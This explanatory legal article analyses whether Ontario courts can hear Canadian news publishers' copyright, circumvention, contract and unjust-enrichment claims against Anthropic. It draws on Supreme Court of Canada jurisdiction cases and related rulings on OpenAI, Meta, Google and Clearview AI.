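# Can an Ontario court hear the Canadian news publishers' copyright claim against Anthropic?

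## The claim against Anthropic and the separate questions called "jurisdiction"

On 6 October 2026, six Canadian news businesses sued Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice (the Superior Court), the province's general trial court. They allege that Anthropic copied their journalism without permission to build and run Claude. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and much of the copying may have happened on computers in the United States. So before the Superior Court considers whether Anthropic broke Canadian law, it may have to decide whether it has authority over the company and the dispute.

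An Ontario court probably has jurisdiction over the publishers' claim against Anthropic. The same publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a very similar case, and on 13 November 2026 the Court of Appeal for Ontario let that case go ahead in the province over OpenAI's objection. The Court of Appeal's rulings on law bind the Superior Court, so the same objection would be harder for Anthropic to win. But a court that has jurisdiction over a copyright claim can still reject it. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether training a model abroad infringes Canadian copyright, and eleven days later the Federal Court struck a claim against Meta, the owner of Facebook, because the training took place in the United States.

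### Who is suing, and for what

*Canadian news publishers sue Anthropic over AI copyright infringement* (Thiessen, 2026) lists six plaintiffs: the Toronto Star, Metroland Media, Postmedia Network, PNI Maritimes, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press, the national news agency. Most headlines refer to four because Torstar owns both the Star and Metroland, and Postmedia owns PNI Maritimes, which runs newspapers in Atlantic Canada. According to PayAuthors' *Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sue Anthropic* (2026), this is the first suit by news organisations against Anthropic. Earlier plaintiffs were book authors and music publishers.

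The defendants are Anthropic and what Thiessen calls its Canadian subsidiary. Thiessen does not give either company's legal name, and the names will matter because a court decides its authority over each company separately. By contrast, Toronto Star Newspapers et al.'s *Statement of Claim* (2024), which opened the publishers' suit against OpenAI, names ten OpenAI entities, all registered in Delaware with head offices in California. The OpenAI suit is on the Commercial List, a Toronto roster of judges who specialise in business disputes. Neither Thiessen nor PayAuthors says whether the Anthropic suit is there too, and PayAuthors knew of no court file number as of 19 October.

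The publishers want money and an order to stop. Their main request is for damages plus the profits Anthropic made from their work. As an alternative they ask for statutory damages, a fixed sum for each infringed work that a plaintiff can choose instead of proving its losses, of up to $20,000 per work. They also want punitive damages, and permanent injunctions that would bar Anthropic from accessing, scraping or using their current and future works without written consent. (Scraping is the automated copying of web pages by a program called a crawler.)

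Thiessen reports a tally of works from 2021 onward in which The Canadian Press leads with 4.2 million, and Postmedia and PNI Maritimes follow with 1.75 million. If a judge found that Anthropic had infringed 1% of the 4.2 million works and awarded the maximum of $20,000 for each, damages would total $840 million. A judge could award less, and in the OpenAI suit the same publishers ask for $20,000 per work or whatever amount the court considers just. Potential damages on this scale still give a defendant good reason to contest jurisdiction first.

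Thiessen also describes two complaints about Anthropic's history. The publishers point to a US court's finding that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, a dispute the company settled for US$1.5 billion. They also say that Anthropic, unlike nearly all its large competitors, has no public licensing deal with a major publisher. These points may help a claim for punitive damages, but they don't connect Anthropic to Ontario.

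### Four allegations and two kinds of copying

The new claim closely follows the publishers' 2024 claim against OpenAI, sometimes word for word. The 2024 claim said that OpenAI had "capitalized on the commercial success of its GPT models". The Canadian Press, itself a plaintiff, quotes the same sentence from the new claim in *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026), with "AI models" in place of "GPT models". The 2024 plaintiffs claimed to produce "the bulk" of Canada's journalistic content, while the 2026 plaintiffs claim "a significant portion", presumably because the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada joined only the first suit. Given this overlap, the 2024 claim is a fair guide to how the publishers probably build their legal case, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic did.

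The publishers make four allegations, the first of which is copyright infringement. The federal Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the sole right to reproduce it, and the publishers say Anthropic reproduced theirs without a licence. This allegation doesn't cover everything on their sites, because news sites carry a good deal of material they don't own, such as agency stories that many other outlets also license. In the OpenAI suit, the publishers claim infringement only for works they own or hold under an exclusive licence. The tally in the Anthropic claim also separates owned works from licensed ones.

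The allegation of circumvention concerns a separate wrong under the same Act. The Act prohibits getting around a "technological protection measure", which is any technical barrier that controls access to a work or restricts copying. A paywall can be one. According to Thiessen, the publishers say Anthropic circumvented paywalls and bypassed network-level protections and login checks. In the OpenAI suit, this part of the claim covers licensed works as well as owned ones, because the wrong is getting past the barrier.

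The other two allegations do not depend on the Copyright Act. The first is breach of contract. The publishers say their websites' terms of use limit readers to personal use, and that Anthropic broke those terms by sending crawlers to collect articles for a commercial product. They must show that Anthropic agreed to the terms, even though a crawler does not click a button to accept them. The second is unjust enrichment, where a plaintiff asks a court to take back a gain that the defendant made at the plaintiff's expense and has no legal reason to keep. The publishers cite the roughly US$125 billion Anthropic had raised and its valuation above US$965 billion as of May 2026, and call both a direct result of value taken from publishers. It is unclear how much of that valuation could be traced to Canadian newspapers.

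A ruling that the Copyright Act does not apply to copying in the United States would seriously weaken the infringement claim and might weaken the circumvention claim. It would not, by itself, dispose of the contract and enrichment claims.

The publishers also complain of copying at two stages, training and retrieval. For training, a crawler gathers pages in bulk and the company later uses the text to develop a model. Retrieval happens afterwards, when a user asks a question and the system fetches web pages for the model to use in its answer. Anthropic uses a separate tool for each, according to EconoTimes' *Canadian Publishers Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Use of News in Claude* (2026), which draws on the company's published crawler policy. ClaudeBot collects material that might go into training, and Claude-User can fetch a page after a user's request.

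Anthropic states in that policy that its bots respect robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, since the file does not technically block crawlers. The policy is in tension with the publishers' account of bypassed logins, but it describes Anthropic's general practice, and no court has yet tested either account.

On geography alone, the publishers' case is probably stronger on retrieval than on training. Suppose someone in Ottawa asks Claude about the city's budget, and Claude-User fetches a story from a Toronto newspaper's site to answer. The publisher and the user are both in Ontario, and the answer arrives there, even if every server in between is in Oregon. A training run may have a much weaker connection to Ontario. The article came from a Canadian publisher, but the copying and everything the company did with the copy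 afterwards may have happened in another country.

Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when The Canadian Press published its report on 19 October 2026. The October coverage mentions no statement of defence and no objection to jurisdiction. Not responding to a reporter has no legal effect and does not show what the company will argue. Any argument by Anthropic against the Superior Court's authority is, for now, hypothetical.

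### Four questions that share a name

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean at least four different things, and much confusion about the OpenAI and Meta rulings comes from failing to distinguish them.

Subject-matter jurisdiction is a court's authority to decide a given kind of dispute. For example, an Ontario landlord who wants to evict a residential tenant ordinarily has to apply to the province's Landlord and Tenant Board instead of the Superior Court, even if the landlord, tenant and apartment are all in Toronto. The Superior Court rarely lacks subject-matter jurisdiction, because it can hear any kind of civil claim unless a statute, or an agreement such as an arbitration clause, sends the claim elsewhere.

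Personal jurisdiction is a court's authority over a particular defendant. Suppose a woman from Toronto breaks her leg at a ski resort in Vermont, flies home and sues the resort in Ontario. The resort may have no tie to Ontario except that one of its guests lives there, so the Superior Court may lack personal jurisdiction even though it routinely hears injury cases. Canadian judges also call personal jurisdiction "territorial jurisdiction" or "jurisdiction simpliciter". The first name is confusing because it sounds like the next question.

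That question concerns the territorial reach of the Copyright Act, meaning whether an act done partly or wholly abroad can infringe Canadian copyright. Suppose a Toronto printing company prints unauthorised copies of a Canadian novel at its plant in Ohio and sells them there. The Superior Court can hear copyright cases, and it has authority over the company because the company is based in Toronto. The printer might still win by arguing that Canadian copyright law does not govern copies made and sold in Ohio and that the novelist should rely on American law. That argument is about whether the novelist has a good claim, and a court can consider it only if it has authority over the case. The Court of Appeal left open the same question about territorial reach, with a model developer in place of the printer and a data centre in place of the plant.

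The last question is whether the court can make orders that take effect abroad. Say the novelist wins and asks the judge to make the printer destroy the copies in the Ohio warehouse. If the printer is a Toronto company, a Toronto judge can pressure it to comply because its managers and bank account are within reach. If it has no people or property in Canada, the order might achieve little until an American court agreed to enforce it. The publishers' request for an injunction raises the same problem. An order that Anthropic stop using their articles altogether would govern what its engineers do in California. A more cautious judge could limit the order to what Claude shows to users in Canada.

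These questions also have different consequences. Without subject-matter jurisdiction, a court cannot hear a case even if both sides want it to. Without personal jurisdiction, it can hear the case if the defendant accepts its authority, which lawyers call attornment and which some defendants have done by accident. If Anthropic won on personal jurisdiction, the publishers could still sue it in the United States. If it won on the territorial reach of the Copyright Act, the publishers would lose their Canadian copyright claim over the foreign copying, whichever Canadian court they had chosen. If it won on the scope of the court's orders, it would still be liable for damages.

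OpenAI lost on its objections to subject-matter and personal jurisdiction. Meta's win in the same month depended on where the training took place, so the two courts did not necessarily disagree.

### Which court binds which

Canada has two sets of courts that can hear a copyright claim. Each province has a superior court with general authority over civil disputes. In Ontario, an appeal from the Superior Court in a case like this one goes to the Court of Appeal. The Federal Court is a national trial court that hears only the kinds of case federal statutes assign to it, including copyright, and its appeals go to the Federal Court of Appeal. A party that loses in either appeal court normally needs permission, known as leave to appeal, to take the case to the Supreme Court of Canada.

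A copyright owner can therefore sue in either a provincial superior court or the Federal Court, and plaintiffs suing AI developers have used both. The law firm Smart & Biggar's *Top five 2025 trends in Canadian copyright law* describes a proposed class action in Québec whose plaintiffs got permission to restrict the class to residents of that province, while the plaintiffs in a related Federal Court case proposed to exclude them. The firm considered the publishers' suit against OpenAI the most advanced of the suits against AI developers in 2025.

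The publishers had a plausible reason to prefer the Superior Court, where they can bring all four of their allegations together. Two of the four rest on contract and unjust enrichment, and the Federal Court has no general authority over such private disputes.

Their choice also determines which precedents bind the judge. Superior Court judges must follow the Court of Appeal, so its ruling on OpenAI binds whichever of them hears an objection from Anthropic, at least where the legal issue is the same. The Federal Court's ruling on Meta does not bind that judge, but Anthropic's lawyers could cite it, and the judge might well find it persuasive, particularly on a point the Court of Appeal did not decide. Only the Supreme Court of Canada can settle a question for both sets of courts. The test that Ontario judges apply to a defendant from outside the province comes from a 2012 Supreme Court decision.

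## Club Resorts v. Van Breda: the test for suing a company based elsewhere

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test that an Ontario judge would apply to Anthropic in *Club Resorts Ltd. v. Van Breda* (2012). The decision covered two cases, each about an accident at a beach resort in Cuba. Club Resorts, a Cayman Islands company, managed both hotels. Victims and their families sued it in Ontario, and it argued that Ontario courts had no authority over it. All seven judges who took part ruled against Club Resorts.

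### Two accidents in Cuba

Morgan Van Breda went to Cuba in June 2003 with Viktor Berg, a professional squash player. An Ottawa travel agent had arranged for Berg to give two hours of tennis lessons a day at a hotel in exchange for a week's room and meals for two people. On the first day, Van Breda was exercising on a metal structure on the beach when it collapsed and left her paraplegic. The couple had lived in Ontario but never moved back, and they were in British Columbia by the time they sued in the Ontario Superior Court.

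Claude Charron, a family doctor, had bought an ordinary all-inclusive package through a travel agency. In February 2002, he drowned on his second scuba dive. His widow returned to Ontario, where she and her children sued.

Mrs. Charron still lived in Ontario, but the Supreme Court of Canada gave that fact no weight at the jurisdiction stage. Ontario judges had previously weighed a range of considerations, including whether it would be unfair to the defendant to hear the case or unfair to the plaintiff to refuse. Justice LeBel, who wrote for the court, thought people should be able to predict where someone can sue them, and he rejected a system made up "on the fly" for each case. He told judges to start from objective links between the dispute and the province.

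### Four links that count

These links are the presumptive connecting factors. In a tort case, meaning a claim over a civil wrong such as negligence or copyright infringement, the Supreme Court of Canada listed four:

- the defendant lives in the province, which for a company means that its head office is there;
- the defendant carries on business in the province;
- the defendant committed the tort in the province;
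- the dispute is connected with a contract made in the province.

The plaintiff needs only one presumptive connecting factor. Without one, the court normally lacks jurisdiction, unless the defendant consents or a traditional ground applies, such as the defendant's presence in the province.

The four links don't include the plaintiff's address or the place where the plaintiff feels the harm. Justice LeBel pointed out that someone hurt in one country may suffer the effects in another and later in a third, so counting the place where harm is felt could let the courts of all three claim the case. A judge also can't combine several weak links into a strong one, since that would bring back the case-by-case decisions he wanted to avoid. So the publishers can't rely on having their newsrooms in Toronto and losing revenue there. They need one of the four links, or a new one that a court is willing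 to recognise.

The Charrons succeeded because Club Resorts carried on business in Ontario. Its corporate group had an office near Toronto, its representatives visited regularly, and the company's own witness admitted under cross-examination that it was in the business of carrying out activities in countries such as Canada to bring in guests. Advertising or a website that people in Ontario could open would not have been enough, because a large company could then be sued almost everywhere. Justice LeBel required "some form of actual, not only virtual, presence" and left open whether online trade could ever qualify, which creates a difficulty in a claim against an AI company.

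Van Breda had much less evidence that Club Resorts did business in Ontario, and she relied on Berg's contract. The travel agent had authority to represent Club Resorts, and the motion judge (the judge who first heard the objection) found that the contract was made in Ontario. The contract was for tennis lessons, which Van Breda had not agreed to give, but it covered her stay and was the reason she was at the hotel. The Supreme Court of Canada therefore accepted that her claim arose from the relationship the contract created.

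Judges can add new links to the list. They compare a proposed link with the existing four and look at how earlier cases, statutes and comparable foreign legal systems treat it. According to the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), courts have already recognised a fifth link, which is claim-related property in the province.

Justice LeBel gave judges a reason to be careful about which links they accept as grounds for jurisdiction, because he expected Canadian courts to enforce foreign judgments that rest on the same links. A rule that let Ontario courts hear a case against any website with Ontario readers would also make it easier to enforce a foreign judgment against a small Toronto publisher with readers in the country where the judgment was made.

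Under the 2012 decision, a court that has jurisdiction over a dispute must hear all of it. Justice LeBel thought it would be unfair to make someone pursue a tort claim in Manitoba and a related restitution claim in Nova Scotia. This rule also helps the publishers, who combine copyright claims with contract and unjust enrichment claims. One good link between Anthropic and Ontario could therefore be enough for all four of their allegations.

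### Rebuttal, and a water taxi in Venice

Once the plaintiff shows a link, the defendant can try to rebut the presumption by proving that the link reveals little or no real relationship between the dispute and the province. Suppose a German carmaker has an office in Toronto, and a tourist from Ontario slips on a wet floor in its museum in Stuttgart. The carmaker could argue that the fall has nothing to do with its business in Ontario. The same reasoning applies when the link is a contract that has little to do with the lawsuit.

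A defendant that committed the tort in Ontario will find it difficult to rebut the presumption of jurisdiction. The Supreme Court of Canada said rebuttal may be possible if the tort took place in several jurisdictions and only a relatively minor part of it happened in the province. An AI company could try this argument if its crawler visited a Toronto website but the company made and used the copies in Oregon.

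In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada divided five to four over rebuttal in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo*. Duncan Sinclair, an Ontario resident, used the concierge service that came with his American Express card to book a family holiday in Europe. From Florence he phoned the concierge again to arrange transport from Venice's airport to his hotel. Amex Canada had another company, Carey International, reserve a water taxi. He was seriously injured when the taxi hit a wooden structure. He and his wife sued Amex Canada, Carey, three Italian companies and others in Ontario, and the Italian companies objected to the case being heard there.

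The motion judge let the claim against the Italian companies proceed. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal five to four. Justice Côté wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice Wagner and Justices Rowe, O'Bonsawin and Moreau. Justice Jamal dissented, joined by Justices Karakatsanis, Martin and Kasirer (Supreme Court of Canada, *Case in Brief*, 2025).

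Justice Côté accepted that Sinclair's card agreement was an Ontario contract connected with the accident, which raised the presumption, though nobody had put the agreement in evidence. But she held that the Italian companies had rebutted it, because an Italian driver had crashed an Italian company's boat in Italy, and Sinclair had been in Italy when he booked it. If his card agreement were enough to establish jurisdiction, any trip booked through a credit card's travel service could bring a foreign business before an Ontario court. WeirFoulds' *Supreme Court grapples with assumed jurisdiction in Italian water taxi accident* quotes her calling that result "unfairness, unpredictability and jurisdictional overreach".

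The dissenting judges took a broader view of the dispute. The Sinclairs alleged that Amex Canada had been careless in hiring Carey, Carey in hiring the Italian companies, and those companies in hiring the driver. Justice Jamal thought these claims belonged together, and sending some of them abroad would leave two courts hearing claims about one accident. He also found a second Ontario contract, between Amex Canada and Carey, for the water taxi, but Justice Côté found no adequate basis for that contract in the pleadings or the evidence.

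Conflict of Laws' *Torts and Tourists in the Supreme Court of Canada* makes the fair point that the majority and the dissent saw the facts so differently that their legal reasoning is hard to compare. A second contract, made in Ontario specifically for the boat ride, would have been a much stronger link to the province than a general card agreement. The majority might therefore have been less strict if it had accepted the dissent's version of the facts.

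Two parts of the majority's reasoning do matter for Anthropic. First, *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo* (Staley, Woodin and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the plaintiff needs a sufficient connection for each defendant, so the Canadian subsidiary's presence, wherever it is, wouldn't automatically let the publishers sue the American parent in Ontario. Second, a judge may consider whether the defendant could reasonably have expected the contract to bring it before an Ontario court. The dissent thought this irrelevant to the Italian companies, which were not parties to either contract. KPMG's *Contracts and jurisdiction* (2025) treats reasonable expectations as part of how judges now measure the strength of a contract's connection to a defendant. A Venetian boat operator has little way of knowing where a passenger's credit card agreement was made, but a company that sells subscriptions to people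 in Ontario would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have expected to be sued there.

### How much the plaintiff has to prove

A judge usually decides jurisdiction before trial, from the written claim, sworn statements and other documents the parties have filed. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised in 2012 that judges would often have to settle disputed facts on a prima facie basis, or on a first look at the evidence. Ontario judges have commonly said this requires a "good arguable case".

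Justice Jamal's dissent in the Supreme Court of Canada's 2025 decision describes "good arguable case" as a low standard that requires only a serious issue to be tried, or some chance of success. The judge takes the facts in the statement of claim as true unless they are implausible or baseless, or the defendant contests them with evidence. If the defendant files evidence about where it operates, the plaintiff may need to file some too. A finding that the publishers have a good arguable case that Anthropic copied articles in Ontario would therefore fall far short of proof that it did, and would not bind the trial judge.

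Justice Côté, writing for the majority, neither adopted nor rejected the "good arguable case" standard. She described the test for finding a connecting factor as relatively undemanding, but noted that the 2012 Van Breda decision had not mentioned the standard and that the Sinclairs and the Italian companies had not argued the point. KPMG expects the uncertainty to last until a later case settles it. The standard remains in use for now. Barry Sookman reports that the judge who heard OpenAI's objection in November 2025, after the Sinclair ruling, applied it.

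The majority was stricter about contracts. Unless the contract is obvious and undisputed, a plaintiff who relies on one must plead facts that show offer, acceptance and consideration (something of value that each side gives the other). This could be hard for the publishers, whose contract claim depends on a crawler having accepted a website's terms of use. They would also have to show that the contract was made in Ontario. The motion judge in the Sinclair case applied the rule that a contract accepted instantly by electronic means is made where the acceptance arrives. If a crawler's visit to a Toronto newspaper's site counts as acceptance, the publishers could argue that the acceptance arrived in Ontario.

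### When a court with jurisdiction declines to use it

A defendant that loses on jurisdiction can still ask the judge to stay (halt) the case under the doctrine of forum non conveniens, so that a court elsewhere can hear it. A judge can't apply the doctrine unless asked. The Supreme Court of Canada requires the defendant to name another court with a proper connection to the dispute and show that it is "clearly more appropriate".

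The word "clearly" matters because more than one court can often hear the same case. Justice LeBel thought a court that has jurisdiction should normally exercise it, and that plaintiffs should not lose their choice of court merely because a comparable one exists elsewhere. The other court has to be better placed to deal with the dispute fairly and efficiently. He also warned judges not to lean too instinctively towards keeping a case, since a plaintiff can sometimes establish jurisdiction on a fairly low threshold.

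The Supreme Court of Canada declined to set a complete list of factors. It mentioned the location of the parties and witnesses, the cost of moving the case, any related lawsuits, the risk of conflicting judgments, and the difficulty of enforcing the result. A model statute that several other provinces have adopted also includes the law that will govern the dispute. Justice LeBel was wary of plaintiffs' frequent argument that they would lose a legal advantage abroad. A foreign court may apply the same law, so a judge should not assume that moving a copyright case to California would turn it into a case under American copyright law.

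Club Resorts failed to move either case to Cuba. The accidents had happened there, and Justice LeBel accepted that a Cuban court could have heard Van Breda's claim. But a trial in Cuba would have been much harder on her than an Ontario trial would be on Club Resorts, and in Charron, halting the Ontario case would probably have split the claims against the defendants between courts. Hardship would be a weaker argument for the publishers, which are businesses with experienced lawyers. The risk of splitting the claims might help them more, particularly if Anthropic's Canadian subsidiary remained a defendant in Ontario.

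Appeal judges defer to the first judge's decision on forum non conveniens unless that judge made an error of law or a clear and serious factual error. So Anthropic would need to make its best case at the first hearing.

### An Israeli newspaper with readers in Ontario

*Haaretz.com v. Goldhar* (2018) shows that a foreign defendant can lose on jurisdiction and still get the case out of Ontario. Mitchell Goldhar, a Canadian businessman, owned a popular Israeli soccer team, kept an apartment in Israel and visited every few months. In 2011, the newspaper Haaretz published an article criticising his management of the team, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018). The article was also available online, and Goldhar sued for defamation in Ontario.

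Defamation takes place where someone reads the statement, so even a few readers in Ontario could mean that Haaretz had committed the tort there. The Supreme Court upheld Ontario's jurisdiction, as *Cyber Libel Updates* records, but decided that Israel was the more appropriate place for the trial. According to a digest in Law Times, the main reasons were that Haaretz had written for an Israeli audience, few people in Ontario had read the article, and most of the witnesses were in Israel. Goldhar also had a significant business in Israel and was well known to the public there.

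Anthropic could make a similar argument about witnesses, since the people who know how it trained Claude are probably in California. It would have more trouble arguing that Ontario is marginal to the dispute, because the publishers are suing over articles they produced and put online in Canada, whereas Goldhar was suing over his reputation in a country where he had chosen to do business.

Six of the nine judges favoured Israel, but for different reasons. Kari (2018), in *SCC defamation ruling sends mixed messages*, counts one main opinion by three judges, three separate concurring opinions, and a dissent by the other three. The law firm Torys complained in *A New Era for Libel* (2018) that Canadian courts had recently been willing to protect intellectual property across the world but might not let people defend their reputations at home. Kari thought the majority's divided reasons sent lower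 courts a "decidedly mixed message" about how to weigh the factors. That leaves an Ontario judge considerable discretion in weighing them in a case about online copying.

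## Equustek, Chevron and H.M.B. Holdings: doing business without an office

The publishers can argue that Anthropic carries on business in Ontario, but that basis for jurisdiction is hard to apply to a company that serves the province only over the internet. Van Breda required an actual presence and left open whether online trade could count as one.

On a literal reading of the 2012 decision, an American software company that sells monthly subscriptions to 200,000 people in Ontario has only a virtual presence there if it has no staff or property in the province. A similar company that rents a room in Sudbury, where one employee looks after a dozen clients, plainly carries on business in Ontario, even though it earns far less there. Whether the literal reading is right depends largely on three later cases: Equustek, about a search engine; Chevron, about an oil company; and H.M.B. Holdings,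 about a Caribbean government.

### Google's crawler and its advertising customers

Equustek, a company in British Columbia, made hardware that lets different pieces of industrial equipment communicate. It accused a former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and then using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left Vancouver and kept selling from unknown locations through a changing set of websites. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. Equustek therefore asked the court to order Google to remove the entire sites from its results worldwide. Justice Fenlon of British Columbia's trial court granted the order in June 2014.

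Google had no office, resident staff or servers in the province. It argued that it only offered a passive website and quoted the 2012 passage about actual presence. Justice Fenlon noticed that Google had ended its quotation just before the sentence about online trade.

*Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015), a decision of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, recounts that Justice Fenlon did not think Google's search pages were passive. They suggested queries as people typed, drew on earlier searches, and recorded users' locations and clicks. Google also sold advertising to businesses in British Columbia, including Datalink, whose ads it was still running at the time of the hearing. These customers dealt with the American company and paid it directly. Their contracts called for California law and courts, but Justice Fenlon held that this did not change where Google was doing business.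 The judge also rejected Google's argument that its advertising was separate from its search engine, because Google offers search for free and makes its money from ads that depend on what people search for.

The appeal judges agreed in June 2015 and added another reason. Justice Groberman held that Google's crawler gathered information in British Columbia, since it collected data that "resides in the Province or is the property of individuals" there. ABlawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, described this as in effect a property argument about personal data. The argument may suit news publishers better than it suited Equustek, because a Toronto newspaper that owns the copyright in its articles still owns it if the articles are stored on a server in Virginia.

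Google warned that, on this reasoning, every country could claim authority over its search engine. Justice Fenlon accepted that this might be so, and said it resulted from Google's decision to do business worldwide. Each country's courts would still have authority only over matters closely connected with that country.

Unlike the publishers, who accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright, Equustek did not accuse Google of breaking the law. British Columbia's courts already had authority over Equustek's dispute with Datalink, and they wanted Google's help, as a bystander, in enforcing their orders. They did not have to decide whether a crawler's visits, without advertising sales, would let someone sue Google for damages in the province.

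The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the injunction by seven to two in 2017, but did not necessarily endorse the lower courts' view of online business. Google barely raised jurisdiction, according to Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*, and the court noted that Google had not challenged the earlier findings. SCL's *Global Orders and Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc* explains that Google objected to the order's worldwide scope and suggested limiting it to Canada or google.ca. The majority held that a court with personal jurisdiction over a company can order it to act outside Canada if the order would otherwise be ineffective. The two dissenting judges accepted that courts have this power but would not have used it against Google. The decision therefore helps the publishers more with their request for an injunction than with jurisdiction.

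### An office in Mississauga

In *Chevron Corp. v. Yaiguaje* (2015), villagers from Ecuador sued in Ontario to collect a judgment they had won there against Chevron over oil pollution. The Ecuadorian judgment was for about US$18 billion, which a higher court in Ecuador later reduced. The villagers sued both the American parent and Chevron Canada, a subsidiary seven levels down the corporate chain, whose shares and assets they hoped to use to pay the parent's debt.

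The Supreme Court of Canada let both claims go ahead, for different reasons. The villagers could proceed against the parent because it owed the money, and a creditor who asks an Ontario court to enforce a foreign judgment does not have to show that the original dispute had any connection with Ontario. Chevron Canada owed nothing under the Ecuadorian judgment and had its head office in Alberta. The claim against it could proceed because the villagers delivered it to the company's office in Mississauga, Ontario, where staff served customers and sought sales.

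That office gave the Superior Court jurisdiction on the traditional ground of presence, which is separate from the four presumptive connecting factors. If a company is present in the province, the court can hear any kind of claim against it, even one about events abroad. Justice Gascon required a direct or indirect presence and business activity that continues "for a period of time". He also repeated the 2012 statement that the presence must be actual.

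Chevron's parent company would have been harder to sue in Ontario without the Ecuadorian judgment, because the first judge found that it did no business there, even though its subsidiary had an office in the province. The publishers have no foreign judgment to enforce, so they would need some other ground for suing Anthropic's American company in Ontario.

### Antigua's four representatives

In 2007 the government of Antigua and Barbuda took over H.M.B. Holdings' beachfront property, and in 2014 the country's final court of appeal ordered the government to pay compensation. H.M.B. sued in British Columbia to enforce that judgment and won by default because Antigua did not respond. It then tried to register the British Columbia judgment in Ontario. An Ontario statute allows this for judgments from other provinces, but gives a debtor a defence if it took no part in the earlier case and neither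 lived nor carried on business in the province where it was heard.

Antigua's connection with British Columbia was a programme that grants citizenship to people who invest in the country. It had contracts with four authorised representatives in the province, who had their own businesses, premises and employees. In *H.M.B. Holdings Ltd. v. Antigua and Barbuda* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the same definition of presence as in the Chevron decision, and all five judges found that Antigua did not meet it. Norton Rose Fulbright notes in *Carry on business Supreme Court of Canada confirms meaning of key phrase* that Antigua had no office or employees in the province and aimed no marketing at its residents. The firm suggests that premises run by an agent on a foreign company's behalf could count as an indirect presence, but Antigua's representatives used their offices to run their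 own businesses.

Chief Justice Wagner also wrote that a virtual presence is not enough if it falls short of an actual one, a passage that York University's *H.M.B. Holdings Ltd. v. Antigua and Barbuda* (2022) discusses. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the court never defined "virtual presence". The court had little reason to do so in a case about citizenship agents, but the definition could decide the issue for a company that sells access to an AI model.

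### Whether the three decisions fit together

The judges' reasons are harder to reconcile than the outcomes, which are easy to reconcile on the facts. Chevron Canada had an office, Antigua had no presence of its own, and Google was constantly dealing with customers in British Columbia.

Anthropic could argue that the Supreme Court of Canada required an actual presence in 2012, 2015 and 2021, and has never approved the British Columbia judges' contrary view. Those judges ruled before Chevron and H.M.B., and their rulings do not bind an Ontario court. Barry Sookman uses Chevron and H.M.B. in this way to criticise the judge who relied on Equustek in the OpenAI case.

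An Ontario decision would also give Anthropic some support. According to Cambridge LLP's *Ontario Court of Appeal rejects Ontario jurisdiction over foreign defendants*, the Court of Appeal refused to find that the foreign Bestway companies carried on business in Ontario merely because shops there sold their products. The comparison is limited, though, because a manufacturer that supplies shops may never deal with the people who buy its goods, whereas an online company that signs up its own subscribers deals with them directly, as Google did with its advertisers.

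The publishers answer that Chevron and H.M.B. were about the traditional ground of presence. A strict test makes sense there because a company that is present in Ontario can face any kind of claim. A presumptive connecting factor gives the court authority over only one dispute, and the defendant can try to rebut it, so the court can accept a weaker link.

Pitel (2021), in *Ducking the Ricochet*, points to a passage in H.M.B. that supports the publishers. The Supreme Court of Canada expressly left open whether "carrying on business" means the same thing for presence as for a presumptive connecting factor, and added that if the thresholds differ, the one for a connecting factor would be lower. This weakens Sookman's criticism, since a court could accept everything in Chevron and H.M.B. and still find that a company with no office carries on business in Ontario for the purposes of a copyright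 claim.

The publishers' reading is the better one, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The requirement of an actual presence comes from Van Breda, which was about connecting factors in tort cases. Justice Gascon said in 2015 that the earlier court had tailored its remarks on carrying on business to such cases, so the publishers can't dismiss those remarks as belonging to another area of law. They have to rely on the question about online trade that the court left open in 2012, which neither Chevron nor H.M.B. answered. Before the OpenAI rulings, an Ontario judge could follow Equustek but did not have to.

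More recent decisions in British Columbia show that contracts with local customers can give a court jurisdiction over a foreign company. Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) describes a proposed class action against several Airbnb companies over short-term rentals that the plaintiff said they had no right to offer. The province's Court of Appeal kept the American company, Airbnb, Inc., in the case because it had made contracts with guests from British Columbia. The court dismissed the claims against Airbnb Canada, which had done some marketing but, on the evidence, was not a party to those contracts and did not carry on business in the province. A Canadian subsidiary can therefore have a weaker connection to a dispute than its American affiliate if the affiliate is the one that deals with the customers. The court applied a British Columbia statute on jurisdiction that has no equivalent in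 Ontario.

### Clearview AI and the reach of privacy law

Like an AI developer, the American company Clearview AI collected its raw material by scraping. Its software copies pictures of faces from public websites and turns each face into a numerical code, so that clients, typically police forces, can upload a photograph and find matches. By 2023 Clearview had 30 billion images. It withdrew from the Canadian market in 2020 during an investigation by federal and provincial privacy commissioners, but it kept collecting pictures of people in Canada.

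In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner prohibited Clearview from offering the service in the province without people's consent to the use of their images. He also ordered it to make its best efforts to stop collecting those images and delete the ones it had. Clearview said it could not comply, although it had agreed to take similar steps for residents of Illinois in a lawsuit there.

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the order on 18 February in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Clearview had done business in the province while it marketed its software there, and the court held that its later scraping was a sufficient connection even without local customers. An Alberta judge had also ruled in 2025 that Alberta's privacy statute applied to Clearview. On 20 April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for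 leave to appeal the British Columbia ruling. The docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision as of 4 June.

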